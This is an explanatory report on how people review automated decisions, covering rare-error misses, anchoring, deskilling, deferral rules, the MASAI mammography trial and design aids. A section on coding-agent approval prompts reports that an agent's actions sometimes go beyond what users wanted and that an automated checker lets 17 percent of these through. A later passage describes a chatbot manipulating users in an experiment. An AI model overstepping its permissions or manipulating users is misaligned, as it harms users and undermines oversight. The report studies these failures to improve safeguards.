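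The shift was larger when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Reviewers at work seldom get such feedback, so laboratory results may exaggerate the problem. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead broaden a category as its members become rarer. A clinician who rarely sees a wrong refusal might then start objecting to borderline refusals.

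The best workplace evidence comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3 percent to about 1 percent, and no radiologist reported noticing the extra cases. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12 percent. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

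False alarms were more common in the laboratory (27 percent) than in the clinic (20 percent), but this difference could be due to chance. By the formulas above, the radiologists had a higher threshold in the clinic (0.16 compared with −0.28) and a lower sensitivity (1.4 compared with 1.8). With only 50 cases of each kind, the difference in sensitivity may not be real. Besides the number of cancers, the settings differed because everyone in the laboratory knew that no patient's treatment depended on the answer. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made the radiologists less careful there.

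The rarity of each particular kind of error also matters. Mitroff and Biggs analysed data from a game in which players screen luggage for 78 illegal items. Players found 92 percent of items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A claims reviewer might likewise get good at spotting a common coding mistake but overlook a fault that she sees once a year.

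All of these people were looking for objects in pictures. Looking for a wrong refusal in a patient's file is a different task, but the same argument about thresholds applies.

### Declining attention

In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments on why radar operators missed signals towards the end of a watch. His volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and had to press a key when it occasionally took a double step. Within half an hour they were missing noticeably more of the double steps.

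*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes early experiments on attention, which used brief signals, from medical screening, where the image remains until the reader moves on. Supervising a machine as it works is similar to the early experiments, because a warning can come and go while the supervisor is looking elsewhere. A claims file, like a medical image, stays on the screen until the reviewer deals with it, but she can still look at it without thinking about it.

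Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested how much mind wandering contributes to missing rare targets. Their 60 online participants each did 1,420 searches for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 percent of searches for one group and 50 percent for the other. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had just been thinking about the task or about something else. They were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when the T was rare.

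This complicates the explanation based on thresholds. If rare targets bore people and bored people stop looking, telling them to be more suspicious will not help much. But the experimenters could not assign mind wandering at random, and they relied on participants to report their own. Paid volunteers searching for Ts may also get bored sooner than radiologists.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) reviewed decades of research on people who monitor automation, much of it in simulated cockpits. They explain both complacency and automation bias mainly by where people direct their attention. People become complacent when other tasks compete with monitoring, and they neglect the system that has been reliable so far. This is a sensible use of limited attention until the system fails. They found the same pattern in experts and novices.

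### The answer on the screen

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first answer or number one sees. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes it as a change in the threshold of evidence a person needs to make a decision. If an AI system has already declared a match, for example, that changes how much evidence an analyst needs to identify a suspect. He may then make different kinds of mistakes than he would without a recommendation, even if his overall accuracy is the same.

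Some of this change is rational. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that a person working with a warning system should use two thresholds, a lower one when the system raises an alert and a higher one when it does not. For example, suppose half of all claims are for unnecessary treatment and the software judges 90 percent of claims correctly. If it refuses a claim, the odds are nine to one that the treatment is unnecessary, so the clinician should want strong evidence before she disagrees.

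*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the theory to people's ability to tell good advice from bad. When the AI is more accurate than the person, a general tendency to accept its advice improves the results. This can hold even for people who are poor at spotting bad advice, because they gain more from following right answers than they lose from following wrong ones.

Some apparent anchoring in experiments may therefore be good reasoning from bad information. The physicians who listened to heart sounds were right about eight times in ten at first, and the experimenters had told them that the AI was right 96 percent of the time. Given those numbers, they should have changed their answer whenever the AI disagreed. They erred by still believing the 96 percent figure after the AI had begun to fail.

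Anchoring does more damage when the displayed answer changes how the reviewer reads the evidence. A clinician who has seen the word "refuse" may search the file for reasons to refuse. If she finds some and treats them as independent confirmation, she counts the software's opinion twice. An experiment that records only final answers can't distinguish this error from sensible reliance on a good system.

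### No independent information

The information available to a reviewer limits her sensitivity (d′). If she has only the file the software used, and the software has already made good use of everything in it, she may be unable to tell its errors from its correct outputs. If d′ is zero, both formulas reduce to Φ(−k), so her catch rate equals her false override rate wherever she sets her threshold.

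The Swiss participants who predicted students' maths results were in roughly this position. They saw only the facts the model used, and the rates at which they changed its good and bad predictions correspond to a d′ slightly below zero. More effort or courage would not have helped them. The child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, by contrast, could look up the correct records.

Gaube and colleagues add that poor attention, motivation or training can make people overlook visible signs of trouble. A reviewer can therefore have a low d′ even with a complete file. To find the cause, an organisation could give someone unlimited time with the same file and see whether she does better.

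### Volume and time pressure

A clerk with 500 refusals to check in an eight-hour day has 58 seconds for each. In a simple model where every second adds an equally useful and independent piece of evidence, sensitivity, d′, grows with the square root of the time spent. Halving the time would cut d′ from 1.5 to about 1.06. With k at zero, the catch rate would fall from 77 to 70 percent and false overrides would rise from 23 to 30 percent. In real files, useful evidence is spread less evenly, so a clerk who stops at page 10 gets nothing from a decisive letter on page 40.

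Direct evidence on time limits is weaker than one might expect. Caruso and colleagues found that the effect of rarity did not differ significantly between searches with short time limits, longer ones and none, though they note that experiments with tight limits tend to use simpler pictures. Slowing people down doesn't reliably help either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that another team led by Wolfe forced participants to answer more slowly without improving their detection of rare targets.

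Reviewers may also miss errors because they limit how long they search. Caruso and colleagues describe a leading account of visual search in which people have a *quitting threshold*, the time they will spend searching before deciding that there is nothing to find. A reviewer who rarely finds an error may quit early even when they aren't busy. Some misses in simple laboratory tasks are just hasty key presses, which participants can correct if they get the chance.

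The harm from time pressure is clearer when objecting takes longer than agreeing. In *Bias in the Loop*, participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. Many review systems let a reviewer agree with one click but require a written justification for an override. The ICO's advice to log a reason for every override is sensible for auditing, but it adds to this difference in effort unless agreeing also takes some work.

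### The personal cost of disagreeing

The best threshold for patients may not be the best one for the reviewer. EDPS points out that people may be afraid to override a system because its recommendation could later prove correct. A clinician who overrides a correct refusal is solely responsible for the mistake, whereas one who confirms a wrong refusal can say that the software and the procedure both supported her.

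The formula for the best threshold shows how much this could matter. In the earlier example, where a missed error did ten times as much harm as a wrong override, a clinician with a d′ of 1.5 should have caught 63 percent of the errors. If she expects twice as much trouble for herself from a wrong override as from a missed error, the threshold that is best for her rises to 2.43, and she catches about 5 percent. She is as skilled as before and may even have noticed most of the errors.

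The evidence that this happens at work comes mostly from individual cases. Managers in some Polish employment offices discouraged overrides, and Robodebt staff had targets that rewarded volume. Plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth allege that it disciplined employees who departed from the software's predictions. None of these cases shows how many errors people noticed and then let through. Experiments show that consequences can shift people's threshold for reporting a problem. In one that Caruso and colleagues describe, participants screening mammograms received feedback that exaggerated how many cancers they were missing, and they began to report too many.

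A reviewer who fears being blamed for the software's errors may also override it too often to protect herself. Whether fear makes her override too much or too little depends on which mistakes her employer notices. An insurer that counts overrides but never looks for missed errors gives her a reason not to override.

### Losing the skill to review

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating industrial plants and similar systems can make the operators' remaining work harder. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to a person, who must watch the system and take over when something goes wrong. The operator's skills fade without practice, yet the operator must still handle the most difficult situations.

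Bainbridge also pointed out that operators can judge whether a computer is working properly only if they know what it should be doing. If a company chose the computer because it makes better decisions than its operators, or uses more information, they can't easily check its decisions in real time. The first operators of an automated plant can draw on years of manual work, but their successors may never have done the job by hand.

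A loan officer who stops assessing applications and only confirms scores might slowly lose her ability to spot a bad one. The study most often cited for this is the Polish one mentioned earlier, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four clinics began using software that marks possible growths on the screen, and switched it on only on scheduled days. The researchers looked only at examinations done without the software, 795 before its introduction and 648 after.

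The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced growths found per examination did not change, which suggests the doctors mainly missed smaller or less dangerous ones.

The study was observational. Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the patients before and after differed in several ways, and that adjustment may not have removed the effect of these differences. The researchers also did not report how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The study had only 19 doctors and too few examinations to study each doctor separately.

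A larger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of similar software. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before they had the software, 26.7 percent while they used it and 27.2 percent after its removal. For inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent. Once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's rate after the removal differed significantly from its rate before the software.

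Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss could be temporary. An earlier eye-tracking study found that doctors moved their eyes less when software was marking growths for them, and that habit might fade once the software is gone. The Norwegian study also excluded growths under 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in doctors' ability to find small ones. Its experienced doctors had gained nothing from the software, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

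Sánchez found no direct evidence of skill loss in medicine apart from the Polish study, and calls that study's result an early signal. Neither study tested Bainbridge's longer-term worry, because all the doctors had learned to do the examination without the software.

### What training can change

Training can raise sensitivity when reviewers lack knowledge. They can learn where the software tends to fail, what its scores mean and what a correct decision looks like, and they can keep making some decisions unaided. They can also learn how accurate the software really is, which would have helped the physicians who believed the 96 percent figure. The experienced radiologists' higher d′ suggests that such knowledge helps, although experience takes far longer to gain than a course takes to complete.

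Training that only tells reviewers to be more vigilant mostly lowers their threshold for calling an output wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, and a reviewer has a d′ (ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones) of 1.5. If vigilance lowers her threshold to zero, she catches 77 errors but wrongly overrides 2,244 correct outputs. If training instead doubled her d′ to 3, and she used the threshold that minimises her total mistakes, she would catch 49 errors and wrongly override 12 correct outputs.

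Training is unlikely to remove the effect of rarity. Caruso and colleagues found that the effect was about as strong in professionals as in novices. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce it. The only one that succeeded was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and that also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the effect "particularly stubborn". Parasuraman and Manzey likewise concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

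Reviewers also miss errors for reasons that training can't fix. A letter may be missing from the file, the reviewer may have too little time, or a manager may punish overrides. An employer can change all three. But rare errors are also easier to miss, and errors will stay rare as long as the software is good.

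## Which cases should go to a person?

*Deferral* is an alternative to having a reviewer check every case. The system leaves some cases to a person and decides the rest. The reviewer then has more time for each case, and if the system chooses those cases well, a larger share of them will be ones it would have gotten wrong.

### The deferral rule

A case should go to a person when the machine's expected loss is greater than the person's expected loss plus the cost of her time. Call the machine's chance of being wrong about the case m, the person's chance h, the loss from an error L and the cost of her time t. The case should go to her if:

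mL > hL + t

Dividing by L gives the machine error rate above which a referral is worthwhile:

m > h + t/L

Suppose an error costs $10,000, a claims clinician is wrong 4 percent of the time and each review costs $50. Sending her a case costs $400 in expected errors plus $50 for her time, or $450. The machine's expected loss is also $450 when its chance of error is 4.5 percent, so cases above that threshold should go to her. For example, a case with a 3 percent chance of machine error has an expected loss of $300 and should stay with the machine, while one with a 10 percent chance has an expected loss of $1,000 and should go to the clinician.

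If an error costs only $500, the threshold rises to 14 percent. If it costs $1 million, the threshold falls to 4.005 percent. No loss is large enough to push it below 4 percent, because below that point the clinician is more likely to make the error than the machine. High stakes therefore justify a referral on grounds of accuracy only if the person is better than the machine at that particular case.

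Deferring to a person works best when the machine's errors are concentrated in cases it can identify. Suppose the machine has a 1 percent chance of error in each of 9,000 cases and a 20 percent chance in each of another 1,000, while the clinician is wrong 4 percent of the time in both groups.

| Who decides | Errors | Cost of errors | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine decides all 10,000 | 290 | $2.9 million | $0 | $2.9 million |
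| Clinician decides all 10,000 | 400 | $4.0 million | $0.5 million | $4.5 million |
| Clinician decides the 1,000 uncertain cases | 130 | $1.3 million | $0.05 million | $1.35 million |

Which cases go to a person depends on whose losses count. A wrong refusal may cost an insurer very little if the patient doesn't appeal, so an insurer that counts only its own losses will refer too few cases. The law also limits which decisions can be left to software. A bank in the EU needs one of the exceptions in Article 22 before it can automate the easy loan refusals, and California's SB 1120 doesn't let insurers do the same with refusals of care on medical grounds.

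### From the reject option to learning to defer

In 1957 the engineer C. K. Chow published an early version of the rule for machines that read printed characters. His machine could leave a character unidentified, which researchers now call the *reject option*. It should do so when the chance that its best guess is wrong exceeds the loss from a rejection divided by the loss from an error.

Chow's rule gives every rejection the same cost. This works if the person who takes over is equally accurate on every case. The clinician in the example costs $450 per referral, which is again 4.5 percent of $10,000.

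But people find some cases harder than others. Suppose a bank's software has a 10 percent chance of being wrong about each of two loan applications. One applicant's tax records contradict each other, but a loan officer can clear this up by phone and would then have only a 2 percent chance of being wrong. The other applicant has almost no financial history, and the officer would have a 15 percent chance of being wrong. Chow's rule treats the two applications alike, although only the first should go to the officer.

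In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced *learning to defer*, in which the system accounts for how the person receiving a case will decide. Mozannar and Sontag developed the method in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). They train a classifier that gives answers together with a rejector that chooses which cases to pass on, so the classifier can specialize in cases where the person is weak. If doctors rarely miss a fracture on an X-ray but often miss early pneumonia, the classifier can be good at detecting pneumonia and poor at detecting fractures, because the rejector can pass the fracture cases to the doctors.

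*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) sets out the mathematics. A program that chooses among n diagnoses gets an extra answer, n + 1, meaning "ask the expert". The penalty for that answer is β for the consultation, plus α if the expert is wrong. Setting α to 10,000 and β to 50 gives the clinician example.

Training a program to minimise this loss directly is hard, because the loss jumps whenever an answer changes from right to wrong, and standard training methods need a loss that changes smoothly. Mozannar and Sontag therefore use a smooth substitute, called a *surrogate loss*. They prove that it is *consistent*, which means roughly that with enough data and a flexible enough program, minimising it leads to the same decisions as minimising the original loss.

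The method needs examples of the expert's own decisions. An organisation may not have these for a new employee, or for staff who have always worked with the software's answer on screen.

### Deciding alone or with the machine's answer

In the basic version of learning to defer, the person decides a referred case without seeing the machine's answer. Many workplaces show her the answer, which can change her error rate. In those workplaces, the h in the rule must be her error rate when she can see the answer, measured on the kind of case that the machine refers.

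The cases sent to a person are those where the machine's answer is least reliable, so anchoring on it could do the most harm. If the clinician is wrong 4 percent of the time alone but 7 percent after seeing the machine's answer, the threshold for sending her a case rises from 4.5 to 7.5 percent, and it would be better to hide the answer. Seeing the answer can also make her more accurate, for instance if it flags a drug interaction she would have overlooked. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) extends the theory to experts who receive advice along with the case.

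In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish breast-screening study, radiologists read the mammograms without seeing the AI's results, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the images went to a joint discussion even if no radiologist had picked them out. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports on a different screening study, in which one radiologist plus the AI found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists did and called back 4 percent fewer women for further tests.

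### When the rule sends the wrong cases

The rule depends on the machine's true chance of error, but a system has only an estimate. The estimate is *calibrated* if about 1 percent of the cases given a 1 percent chance of error are wrong, and likewise for other percentages. Suppose that 500 of the 9,000 easy cases in the table have a true chance of error of 20 percent, not the estimated 1 percent. The machine would keep these cases and make 100 errors where the bank or insurer expected five. Total errors would rise from 130 to 225, and no clinician would see the 95 additional errors.

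EDPS warns against assuming that automated systems will hand unusual cases to a person. It describes a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla in Autopilot mode failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky. Because the software hadn't detected the truck, nothing would have triggered a report of uncertainty. EDPS adds that even a system that registers high uncertainty may carry on unless its designers have built in a way to hand the case over.

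Designers can add fixed triggers that don't depend on the machine's confidence. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that alerts an official when someone's income records conflict with the income they declared. Such triggers help only with problems that someone has anticipated.

A calibrated estimate can also become inaccurate when conditions change, such as when fraudsters adopt a new method or a hospital starts treating a different group of patients. Sánchez describes a sepsis warning model, already in use, that scored only 0.63 when researchers tested it independently, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Staff can notice an absurd warning about one patient, but routine use had not revealed the decline in this model's estimates across many patients. The person's error rate can change too, so an organisation has to keep measuring both that and the model's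 accuracy.

The rule also assumes that someone is always available to take the case. If too many cases arrive, either people wait, as some patients did in the WISeR trial, or staff work faster and make more mistakes. If haste doubled the clinician's error rate to 8 percent, the threshold would rise to 8.5 percent, and every referral between 4.5 and 8.5 percent would do more harm than good.

A better response is to raise the threshold until the number of referrals matches the staff available. Suppose the clinicians have time only for cases with at least a 10 percent chance of machine error. The formula gives this threshold if a review costs $600, which is $50 for the clinician's time plus the $550 she could have saved by taking the next case in the queue instead. The employer could therefore pay far more than $50 for an extra review and still save money.

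### The Swedish MASAI trial

The best field test of this kind of sorting is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish breast-screening trial. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* describes it as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. The trial tested whether an AI score could be used to decide which mammograms needed a second radiologist.

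Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to AI-supported breast screening or standard reading by two radiologists. The software, Transpara, scored each examination in the AI group from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or higher. In an early analysis of the trial, about 90 percent of examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

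The results came out in stages. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported what the radiologists found at screening and how much reading they did. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening did not find and that were diagnosed before a woman's next screening round, or within two years of her last screening. The interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

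| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer not called back (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
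| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44.2 percent fewer readings than those in the other group and found 29 percent more cancers per 1,000 women (6.4 compared with 5.0; 95 percent confidence interval for the increase, 9 to 51 percent). There was almost no increase in false alarms.

The interval cancers matter more for deferral, because they show what happened to women whose cancers the radiologists missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method as no worse if they could rule out a 20 percent increase. The upper limit of the confidence interval, an 18 percent increase, just met this standard. The difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance, although Lund University announced "fewer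 missed cancer cases" in its headline.

The interval cancers in the AI group also looked less dangerous. Fewer were invasive (75 compared with 89) and fewer were large or advanced (38 compared with 48), though Gommers and colleagues report these figures only descriptively.

It is also unclear how much the women benefited from having more cancers found at screening. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the others may have been slow-growing tumours that the next screening would have found in time, and some might never have caused harm. Of the additional cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were *in situ*, meaning that they had not spread into surrounding tissue. About half of these in situ cancers were high-grade, the type more likely to become dangerous. Sánchez points out that the trial was not designed to measure overdiagnosis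 (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI tested a cautious form of deferral in which the software never decided alone. If the software wrongly gave a woman a low score, she lost the second reading, but one radiologist still read her mammogram. That safeguard matters because the software correctly classifies only about half of interval cancers, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Some of the others may not have been visible when the woman had her mammogram, in which case a second radiologist would not have found them either.

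The trial also made two changes at once. It used the AI score to set how many radiologists read each examination, and it showed radiologists the scores and marks. The first change explains most of the reduction in readings, but the second may have contributed more to the extra cancers found. A third group, in which the score only set the number of readers, could have separated the two effects. Programmes in Denmark and Germany have also reported finding about one more cancer per 1,000 women with AI, but neither result comes from a randomised trial. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* cautions that such gains depend on the software and on how a clinic uses it.

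### Approval prompts for AI agents

When an AI agent writes software, the question of whether to involve a person can come up many times an hour. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, published by the company Anthropic, explains that its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user before every change to a file and every *shell command* (a typed instruction to the computer). Users accepted 93 percent of prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 percent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

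Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, who each worked through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated checker blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

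Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were probably less careful because they weren't working on their own projects. The announcement also doesn't give the testers' false override rate. But the test suggests that a prompt before every command is a weak safeguard.

The deferral rule shows which prompts are worth the interruption. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful and c the share of harmful actions that the user catches. Without a prompt, the expected loss is pL. With one, it is p(1 − c)L plus the cost of the user's time, t. Ignoring safe actions that the user wrongly refuses, a prompt is worthwhile if:

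p > t/(cL)

Suppose a prompt takes 25 cents' worth of the user's time and the user catches 13.6 percent of harmful actions. If a bad edit to a file costs $5 to undo, asking makes sense only if the chance of harm is above 37 percent. Even if the user caught every harmful action, the chance would have to be above 5 percent. If the action could delete a customer database at a cost of $10,000, asking makes sense whenever the chance of harm is above about one in 5,400.

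This is the argument for asking only about actions that could cause large losses or can't be undone. If someone can undo an action and notices the problem in time, L is only what it takes to undo it. Asking less often may also make people better at answering, since the testers caught more dangerous commands when they had seen fewer prompts. Too many prompts can lead users to turn them off. Anthropic found that 25 percent of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

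Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of its requests to carry out single actions. They may reject a plan because they want something else rather than because it is dangerous, but the difference suggests that people consider a plan more carefully than another command in a long series.

In August 2026, Anthropic made its automated checker, called auto mode, the default for several account types. Actions that only read files go ahead without a check, as do edits inside the user's project, because the user can review them later in version history. The checker examines most other actions and blocks those that would, for example, destroy data, send it outside or change shared systems. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

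The checker can also be confidently wrong. In a test on 52 real agent actions that went further than the user wanted, the checker let 17 percent through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" some code has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. When the checker allows such an action, the user never gets a prompt. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

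### Checking the cases that nobody sees

Under any deferral rule, people see only the cases that the machine refers. Their corrections show how often it is wrong when its confidence is low, but not when its confidence is high. An organisation could refer 1,000 of its 10,000 monthly cases and correct every error in those 1,000 without learning that the machine had become unreliable on the rest.

Reviewing a random sample of the cases that were not referred to a person can reveal errors among them. The sample has to be random because choosing cases by the machine's confidence would rely on the estimate that needs checking. If a careful review of 300 random cases finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1 percent (the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval). The review could still miss a problem that affects only a small group, so the organisation may need separate samples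 for groups such as people with foreign documents.

The people who check the sample also make mistakes. If the machine is wrong in 1 percent of 300 cases and the reviewer in 4 percent, they will disagree in about 15 cases, and the reviewer will be wrong in about 12 of those. Someone therefore has to look at each disagreement again, with more time or better information, before counting it as a machine error. If both make the same mistake, the case will still look correct.

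Sometimes later events show whether a decision was right. The MASAI researchers could count interval cancers because they followed the women for two years, including those whose mammograms had low scores. A bank can likewise see whether the borrowers it approved repay. But it can't find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid unless it approves a few of them at random or has someone reassess their files.

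## How can review be designed and tested so that it catches errors?

Deferral can send the right files to a reviewer, but she still has to spot what is wrong with them. An organisation can help by changing what her screen shows and when, adding a second reviewer, or giving her more time. To find out whether these changes work, it has to test her on outputs it knows are wrong.

### Judging before seeing the answer

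Cognitive forcing is meant to give reviewers a view of their own to compare with the software's. In the best-known experiment on it, Buçinca and colleagues (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested swaps and explained them, but in a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates.

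With the plain designs, participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation straight away. The three forcing designs made them decide first and then revise, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. When the AI was wrong, participants picked the right ingredient 8 percent of the time with the plain designs and 27 percent with forcing. Without any AI, they picked it 49 percent of the time, so forcing recovered a little less than half of the lost accuracy.

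Across all the meals, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy (57 percent compared with 56). The AI was wrong in a quarter of the meals, so these averages imply that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72 to 67 percent. With forcing, participants caught more bad suggestions but also rejected more good ones. At those rates, forcing would reduce total errors only if the AI were wrong more than about a fifth of the time, though a small change in the averages would move that threshold a lot. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. This would fit well with deferral, because the software is most often wrong in the cases it refers.

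Forcing mostly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, they chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement 11 percent of the time with forcing and 2 percent without. For everyone else the figures were 6 and 3 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. People who trusted and liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so an employer who lets staff vote on the design may end up with a poor one.

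Later results are less encouraging. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues did no better when they judged first. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people made choices, such as which hotel to book, while a chatbot tried to manipulate them. Participants who had no help chose what the chatbot steered them towards 71.7 percent of the time. A warning at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7 percent. When participants also had to write a reply to the warning, the figure was 63.0 percent, not significantly different from either of the others. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. *AI Watchdog* also cites Vejandla and colleagues (2026), who found that forcing failed to reduce the influence of a biased AI on decisions about mental-health emergencies.

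Requiring people to judge a case before they see the software's answer sometimes changes how often they agree with it without making them better at spotting its errors. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of eye doctors' views on anchoring, describes an experiment in which people who diagnosed X-rays before seeing the AI's answer were less likely to agree with the AI and found it less helpful. Less agreement is an improvement only if the extra disagreements occur where the AI is wrong.

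A reviewer could also decline to decide a doubtful case rather than guess, but people seem reluctant to do so once they have seen an answer. Across the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants almost stopped answering "I don't know" when they could get AI advice, although the advice was usually wrong. Paying them for accuracy restored only some of those answers. Clinicians might therefore use a "not sure" button on a claims screen more often if they had to rate their confidence before seeing the software's finding.

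### Explanations that a reviewer can check

An explanation can help a reviewer find an error, but it can also make a wrong output more convincing. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which explanations led people to trust an AI's recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong.

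A newer experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), separates the two effects. Its AI combined several kinds of input and was right 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw only its overall advice, while others also saw what each kind of input suggested, along with explanations. The extra information raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 67.8 to 77.4 percent, but it lowered the share of wrong advice that they overrode from 43.8 to 35.4 percent.

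The fuller screen barely improved participants' ability to tell wrong advice from right (d′ was about 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the plain screen). It mostly made them readier to agree. Because the AI was usually right, they still responded correctly to more of its advice (66.9 percent, compared with 61.8). This is a good result for software that helps people decide, but a bad one for review meant to catch errors.

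Explanations work better when they make checking a suggestion easier than redoing the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this with 731 people solving mazes, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. Participants relied less on wrong suggestions when a hard maze came with an easy-to-use explanation, and when they could earn more for a correct answer.

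In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong and colleagues (2025) gave 264 people shortest-route problems and asked another 210 to correct spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, and full explanations reduced it more. The researchers had expected partial explanations to engage people more than full ones, because readers would have to fill in the rest. People can verify the answers to both tasks, for instance by adding up the distances along a route.

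A claims clinician can check the explanation "refused because the file contains no record of physical therapy" by searching the file. "Refused because of a low necessity score, mainly due to age and diagnosis" gives her nothing to look for. Even an explanation she can check directs her to one reason and may distract her from a problem that the software did not take into account.

The software could also give reasons why its output might be wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which people relied less on wrong outputs when given such *counter-explanations* than when given ordinary explanations. But counter-explanations could easily lead reviewers to override more correct outputs, because the software would give reasons to doubt those too.

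### Warnings from other models

A warning from a separate system can give the reviewer information that the first system did not use. Qazi and colleagues tested such a warning in their second trial, a preprint from June 2026. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The design partly resembled that of the first trial, but every physician met the errors, and only the warnings differed.

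One group of physicians saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for each recommendation. The rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families, and was shown as a number and a coloured traffic light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the group without warnings (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

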